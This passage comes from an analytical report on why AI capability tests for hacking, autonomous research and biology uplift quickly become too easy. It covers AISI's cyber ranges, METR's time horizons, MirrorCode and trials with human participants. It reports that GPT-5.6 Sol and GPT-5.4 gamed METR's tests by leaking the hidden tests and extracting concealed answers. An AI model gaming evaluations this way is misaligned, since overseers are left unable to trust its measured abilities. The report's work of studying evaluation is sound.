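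AISI also converts its results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, explains the method. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI then runs a model on all the tasks and uses its success rates to estimate the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. To calculate a doubling time, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models' horizons over time.

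In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and it is close to the 4.2 months that AISI derives from METR's data on software tasks. The November and February estimates are both based on a small number of models.

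Each model may use at most 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. The cap keeps results comparable over time, but it also makes models look weaker than they are. In a test in late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73 million tokens, at a cost of $168. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6, and almost any attacker could spend more. The capped horizon is therefore useful for measuring the speed of progress, but a short horizon is poor evidence that a model is safe.

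Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then solved even the longest tasks in the suite. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap. To estimate an 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough for a model's success rate to fall to about 80%. If the model still succeeds almost every time at 12 hours, its horizon is longer than that, but testers can barely distinguish a horizon of 40 hours from one of 400.

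Raising the required success rate to 99% would not help much, because six tasks with a few attempts each are too few to distinguish 99% from 95%. AISI also has few human timings for these tasks, so their estimated lengths are uncertain. AISI says that without the token cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

Models exceeded the suite's range sooner than its trend implied. An increase from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 12 hours is about five and a half doublings, which would take 26 months at the February rate. But Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was already beyond what the suite could measure. AISI did not know whether the two new models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and could find out only with longer tasks.

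The same tasks were still useful for measuring weaker models. In July 2026, AISI used 70 of them to test GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, with five attempts per task under the same cap. It performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hacking models four months earlier. Tests that no longer measure the leading models can therefore still show how quickly those models' abilities become available without a developer's safeguards.

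### The first two cyber ranges

AISI recognised the limits of puzzles early. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) described them as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. A real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines, and one missing skill can stop the whole operation.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates such an attack on a company. To steal data from a protected internal database, the model must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details and move from machine to machine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps in nine milestones, so a model that never reaches the database still gets a score. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

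Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result doesn't measure its skill with industrial equipment.

By May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. The first completions of Cooling Tower are firmer evidence of progress. They came from a newer version of the same model, so a test result can go out of date between releases.

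Scores on the ranges also depend on the token budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on both ranges. Each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the cap on its short tasks, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model would also fail for an attacker with a larger budget.

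Neither range was strictly saturated in May 2026, since the best model still failed 4 in 10 attempts on one and 7 in 10 on the other. The ranges could still measure reliability and cost, but they could no longer show that the leading models were unable to carry out a long attack on a weakly protected network.

### Zero Energy

AISI responded with a series of harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing commercially sensitive research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the range's protections, including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines.

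The main difference from the earlier ranges is that AISI planted no route through the network. The model received a machine with standard attack tools and a connection to the network, but no login. Its task was to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering the stored hash, or scrambled form, of the administrator's password. It had to find out whether this was possible.

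AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Both Astra models ran experiments on the protected services and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

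AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that "it was solved the first time we used it". This result is stronger evidence that tests fell behind than most of the score record. A score near the maximum may only mean that a test was easy, but Zero Energy's experienced builders had meant it to be hard and expected it to last longer.

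A fault in the range weakens the result somewhat. AISI had intended the models to break into the outward-facing computers first, but a misconfigured router let them pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly. The fault cannot explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and failed. But the test showed only what the models could do once inside the network, not whether they could have broken in.

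GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement over GPT-6 Astra can be measured by time and cost but not by success rate, because every completed attempt succeeded. The median successful attempt took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The lower cost also matters to defenders, because more people can afford to repeat a cheaper attack.

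### The missing defenders

Completing a range does not show that a model could succeed against a defended company. The networks in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no staff watching for intruders and little detection software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. In a real company, a security team might notice the first clumsy scan and disconnect the machine. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders for this reason.

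Zero Energy only partly meets the objection. It had automated protection, but nobody, human or AI, responded to incidents. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that guards stored login details, because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which most companies now rely on. The median attack took more than 15 hours, which would have given an alert team plenty of time to react. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

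But many organisations have no such team. Haigh also noted that the Zero Energy range may be more secure than many live company networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports.

How much the lack of defenders matters depends on what a test is for. An undefended range works well for ruling out dangerous capabilities, because a model that cannot attack an unguarded network is unlikely to succeed against a guarded one. Once models finish the range, it can no longer serve that purpose, with or without defenders. The lack of defenders matters when someone treats a completed range as evidence that a model can attack well-defended companies. Zero Energy comes nearest to supporting that conclusion, since it resembles part of OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold for hacking,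 which covers novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. It still falls short because it had no active defenders.

Other features of the tests make the results too low. AISI ran the models without human help, and it expects that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve performance. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. However, AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so the results are closer to what someone could do with a stolen or unprotected model than to what a customer could do with the public version.

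### How long the tests lasted

These tests have no official cut-off below which a model counts as safe, so their useful lives can't be measured as exactly as those of the biology tests. In the table, a set of puzzles counts as finished once a leading model solves nearly all of it, and a range counts as finished once a model completes it.

| Test | In use since | Earlier score | Latest score reported here | Useful life |
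|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | August 2024 | 60% with one attempt (Sonnet 4.5) | 93% with one attempt, 100% with 30 (Opus 4.6) | At most 18 months |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | 29.8% (Sonnet 4.5) | 66.6% (Opus 4.6) | Not over in February 2026 |
| AISI's timed tasks | By November 2025 | 16-minute horizon (Sonnet 4.5) | All six longest tasks, every attempt (Mythos Preview) | Over by May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Paper early 2026 | 16 of 32 steps on average (Opus 4.6) | 6 of 10 attempts (Mythos Preview) | Under three months from the paper |
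| Cooling Tower | Paper early 2026 | Unsolved, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts (Mythos Preview) | Under four months from the paper |
| Zero Energy | Late 2026 | No attempts (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 12 of 12 attempts (GPT-6.2 Astra) | None |

The first two ranges were short-lived partly because AISI published them late. It was already designing ranges by February 2025 and may have learned a good deal from them before describing them publicly. Late publication does not explain Zero Energy's short life, because AISI had not used that range before the Astra models solved it. However, all three ranges come from one institute, and the Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models. Private companies were also building harder tests in 2026, and one of them, the testing firm Irregular, released a new benchmark in June.

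## Score records of long software and AI research tasks

AISI's time horizons for hacking follow a method that METR first used on software tasks. Developers use these tasks to watch for a different danger, that a model able to do AI research by itself might speed up the building of its successors beyond what people can check. METR's main task suite stopped giving reliable figures for the strongest model in May 2026, a little over three months after METR enlarged it. A month later, METR found that its result for another model depended mostly on how it counted cheating. Longer tests still had room for higher scores, and models did much worse on real research than on METR's tasks.

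### From success rates to a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program can check nearly every result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals who average about five years' experience, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the model, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate. METR then runs the model six times on each task. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several reviewers decide how to score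 them.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*. METR uses a logistic curve on the logarithm of the time, which can be written as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The fitted values of *a* and *b* are those that best match the model's results. At a 50% success rate the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% time horizon is the time at which *a* = *b* log₂ *t*, or *t* = 2^(*a*/*b*).

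As an invented example, suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and its odds of success halve each time task length doubles. Its odds are 4 to 1 at one hour, 2 to 1 at two hours and even at four hours, so its 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is four hours. At 16 hours, its predicted success rate is 20%.

A model with a four-hour horizon usually finishes tasks several times faster than a person would, so four hours is not how long the model works. Its chance of success also varies among four-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

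In the 2025 paper, the best models, such as o3, had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### A suite with too few hard tasks

Some of METR's tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems it published in November 2024. Experts worked on each problem for eight hours. Given two hours each, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. So in 2024, testers could still find the limits of a leading model by allowing eight hours for a problem.

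That had become difficult by January 2026, when METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It had 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. (METR had human timings for only five of the 31.) The extra tasks made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite to 2.3 times the estimate of 320 minutes on the new one. Even so, METR warned at the release that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

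On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for the model, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks last 16 hours or more.

Five tasks are too few to determine the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half. A model with an even chance of being able to do each task would complete one to four of them about 94% of the time. Repeating each task six times helps less than it seems to, because a model often gets the same result every time. The fitted curve can still produce an estimate in this range, but the estimate depends heavily on the model's results on shorter tasks and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape.

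Small decisions by the testers also matter more near the ceiling. In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to PulseAugur's *METR clarifies AI time horizon metric, highlighting modeling assumptions and limitations*. The choice of tasks has a larger effect. Moving from the old suite to the new one raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizon of one GPT-4 version by 57%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR attributes the change mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

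None of this casts doubt on whether models improved. On the same suite, GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes and Opus 4.5's was above five hours, and no reasonable choice of tasks would reverse that order. But METR could no longer use the suite to tell whether a new model was a little or a lot better than Mythos Preview. It also had no horizon for some leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, when it added Mythos Preview. A single evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks.

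Anthropic's own tests ran short of hard tasks earlier. A model reaches the company's entry-level researcher threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher there. Anthropic's tests for this threshold included the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from open-source software projects, and its second internal suite of AI research tasks. Each had a fixed pass mark for ruling the threshold out, and in November 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached both marks. In February 2026, its card for Opus 4.6 described most of its automated tests in this area as saturated, and the company relied on a survey of its staff instead.

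These tests could only rule out a capability, so they could not show that a model was able to replace a junior researcher, who has to keep a project going for weeks and notice when an approach is failing. But Anthropic lost an easy way to show that its models were still below the threshold.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran the same suite on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a result it could not interpret. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described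 the expected answer.

METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to more than 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

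Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut first. Counting it as a success credits the model with software it never wrote. Discarding cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

The standard rule can make a capable model look weak, which is a dangerous error when the goal is to show that a model is safe. The rule is still a sensible default for ranking models, since a user who asks for a working program does not want one that passes the tests without working.

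This problem differs from the one with Mythos Preview, which METR could have measured better with twenty more tasks of 30 or 100 hours. Those tasks would not have settled GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon if the model had cheated on them too. METR needed tasks that are harder to cheat on, or a better way to tell what the model could have done honestly. It had already removed or revised some easily exploited tasks when it built the 2026 suite. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so part of the measured horizon may reflect how firmly a task forbids shortcuts.

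A milder case had occurred a few months earlier. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item by Smith, reports that GPT-5.4 had a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule and 13 hours with the exploits counted. If those figures are right, the choice of rule roughly doubled GPT-5.4's result and multiplied a later OpenAI model's result by more than twenty.

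METR's own task suite did not give a usable number for GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. On that basis, it did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Both kinds of evidence are reasonable, but using the scores made an independent tester dependent on the developer, and an argument from the trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it.

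### MirrorCode

In the first half of 2026, METR's main candidate for a longer test was MirrorCode, which it funded and developed with Epoch AI. Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026) announced the first results in April, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) covered the full launch in June.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests whether a model can rebuild an entire existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs range from small Unix utilities to language interpreters and tools for biologists. The model can run the original as often as it likes, read its documentation and see sample tests, but has no internet access. Its version must give exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of these tests are hidden from the model.

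The budgets are far larger than is usual for a coding benchmark. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same work would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, and even the lower figure is well beyond the range of METR's suite.

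The estimate is a judgement rather than a measured time, and its upper end is about eight times its lower end. The best versions of gotree failed one test out of 2,001. Under MirrorCode's rule, a program counts as solved only if it passes every test, so these versions don't count, though Epoch AI reasonably regards the result as nearly perfect.

When MirrorCode launched, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex programs, The Decoder reported. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to a passage from the launch that Clark (2026) quotes. Scores therefore had plenty of room to rise, unlike those on most of the biology tests. The 56% is probably out of date, since developers have released several stronger models. Epoch AI's public ranking now leaves out the smallest programs and uses different budgets, so its scores are not comparable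 with that figure. Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

MirrorCode deals with cheating better than METR's older suite. Epoch AI copies the model's code to a separate machine that doesn't have the original program, so the code cannot call it, and code that only returns memorized outputs fails the hidden tests. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded with the current setup.

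Contamination is harder to exclude because the target programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild others they apparently had memorized. Memorization can't explain all of the results, but it may have raised the scores.

The larger limitation is that the model has the original program as a complete specification and can check its work against it at any time. Such long tasks can be graded only because that program exists. A person who builds something new has no such reference. MirrorCode supports the claim that models can do some coding projects that would take people weeks, provided that someone has already settled exactly what the result should be.

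### Tidy tasks and real research

Critics of time horizons say that short or tidy tasks with automatic scoring exaggerate what models can do in real research. METR largely agrees about the tasks, which it describes as much cleaner than most paid work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks.

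OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on its research staff's use of coding agents, estimates that the agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Both October rates were below 50%, although METR had put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in the spring. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

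In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from these data and similar data from Google that models reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening.

Part of this gap arises because METR times its tasks on people new to the project, while a company's own researchers already know the code. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of about three at OpenAI and four at Google, which is still large. The benchmark figures are also extrapolated from a general index of model ability rather than measured.

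An 80% horizon is also sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written. If 15% of requests were too vague to satisfy, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for this, but it is uncertain how large the adjustment should be.

His claim of slow progress holds less well at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents scored 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, up from 23% on tasks half as long in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of tasks they could do at that level of reliability at least doubled in seven months. Progress may well have been slower at success rates near 80%, which matter more to a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised.

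Other results from late 2026 are consistent with OpenAI's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a 16-hour horizon as proof that a model can do two days of a researcher's job, but it does not mean the tests can still rule out danger. Tidy tasks can do that while models fail them, because a model that fails when the goal is clear and the feedback immediate is unlikely to manage a vague project. Once models pass, testers need evidence from messier work to tell whether a threshold is still out of reach. In late 2026 that evidence suggested that full automation of research was still out of reach, but much of it came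 from developers' internal records, which outsiders cannot reproduce.

METR has moved towards such work. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it in September, and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and did not set out to check any threshold in the company's policy.

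In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results from METR's capability tests of public models. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement.

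In one of the new tasks, a model designs an AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then score. They found none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar." Perhaps a design can be just good enough to pass without being one that METR would use. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

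These tasks leave models room to improve, and a model seems unlikely to pass them by reading a hidden answer file. But they depend on the judgement of a few people, and a rating such as "borderline" cannot be plotted on the same curve as the older horizons. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

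## Controlled trials with human participants

When a biology test becomes too easy for models, testers can run an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. In the largest laboratory trial so far, models from mid-2025 did not clearly help novices complete the work. But models of the same generation made novices several times as accurate on computer-based biology problems. Both results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models.

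### Why a trial can outlast a quiz

A model's perfect quiz score may not show whether a beginner using it could keep human cells alive or assemble a piece of DNA. A trial can measure this no matter how much the model knows, because the participant has to produce the result. The control group also shows how many people would have succeeded without the model. Anthropic explained in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that rule-in tests are harder to run than rule-out tests, partly because they typically involve uplift trials.

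Trials can have ceilings too. A trial that uses quiz questions has the same maximum score as the quiz. Testers can leave more room for scores to rise by choosing a task that hardly anyone completes, but then they have few successes to compare, so the result is imprecise.

The result also depends on how well participants use the model, which outcome the testers choose and which version of the model they test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that the field has virtually no established standards and that even the meaning of "uplift" varies. RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance, while the UK institute uses it for help with harmful real-world tasks. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against directly comparing uplift figures from different kinds of trial.

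The early trials found little benefit from access to a model. RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with models from summer 2023 and some with only the internet. The two groups' plans were about equally viable, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant.

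### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

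The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks modelled parts of reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. In the core series of tasks, participants had to grow human cells, assemble two rings of DNA and produce the gene-therapy virus AAV. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

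Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed more useful for individual parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

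The models did worst at helping with DNA assembly. They often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Part of the problem may have been how people used them. With software tools, Claude Sonnet 4, which was available to participants, scored 96% on a related ABC-Bench task, designing DNA fragments. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. However, participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have helped much.

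Unlike real attackers, participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier. But they could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, which made it harder.

### What nine completions can exclude

Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the comparison is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

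Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and their sample was large enough to detect that difference. At the rates they saw, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The null result therefore doesn't rule out that AI doubled the success rate, but it is hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, so the true success rate for similar novices using mid-2025 models is unlikely to be above about 13%.

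Hong and colleagues later combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. For the core sequence of tasks, the estimate was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The tasks were not independent. If they had been, making success 1.42 times as likely on each of three tasks would have nearly tripled the chance of completing all three.

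Even this imprecise result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The survey also asked about the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning from the trial that novices find the work harder than most experts had thought, with or without AI, respondents lowered their median estimate of that risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

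*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study at Los Alamos, argues that uplift studies should not test for statistical significance at all. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes people's work, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The step-by-step records in Hong and colleagues' trial do show benefits that the completion rate misses. But a developer with a capability threshold needs to decide whether a model has reached it, and without a measured effect, that decision is largely a matter of judgement.

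### Why novices did much better on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based tasks, including the VCT, LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench. Ten people without science backgrounds answered quiz questions, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with AI or without it.

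The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so it overstates how many times more accurate novices were with AI. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, which gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about 3.5, which is still a large effect. For comparison, the cell culture results in the laboratory trial give an odds ratio of about 1.8.

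The difference in tasks explains the gap between the trials better than newer models do, because participants in both could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, although few in the computer trial used Opus 4. On most of the computer tasks, the models working alone scored higher than novices who had their help, so a novice could do well by recognising a good answer and copying it. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the experts' average. In a laboratory, a person with the right answer still has to carry out the procedure, notice when cells look unhealthy and avoid contaminating them.

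The long-form virology tasks were the only computer tasks on which novices did not score higher with AI. They scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it, a difference that may well be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants did not need a model to find it. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable. Still, the result suggests that much of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from help with finding and interpreting information.

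The two trials also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over many separate problems, while the main outcome in the laboratory trial required success on three difficult tasks. Some of the computer trial's participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, whereas the laboratory participants had four hours of training.

The two results are compatible, because mid-2025 models could help novices a great deal with biology problems on a screen but only modestly, if at all, with completing an experiment. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that casts doubt on how much of a barrier hands-on laboratory work is, partly because current models can give accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. But the laboratory trial suggests that novices may fail even with good guidance. The trial does not show how people with laboratory training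 would do, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with experts.

The computer trial is also more prone to saturation than the laboratory trial because it reuses existing tests. On ABC-Bench's fragment-design task, novices already averaged 77.8% with AI, compared with 16.7% without AI. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 100% on that task by itself. Repeating the trial with newer models could show how well people use them, but scores would have much less room to rise.

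### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has run smaller and faster trials as part of its pre-release tests. For Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the others could also use a model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group averaged 25%, compared with 42% for people using Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for those using Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calculated these results as 1.70 and 2.53 times the control group's score. It considered anything up to 2.8 times an acceptable risk and five times or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8 times, but so close that Anthropic could not rule out the danger. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

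The groups were so small that a few unusually good or bad control plans could have determined whether the result for Opus 4 fell above or below 2.8. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the same score with Opus 4 would have been 3.2 times the control average. At 30%, it would have been 2.1 times.

The laboratory trial would have been slightly more reassuring by these cut-offs, since even the upper end of its confidence interval, 2.62, is below 2.8. But Anthropic had set the cut-offs for a whole weapons pathway, and the trial covered only part of one.

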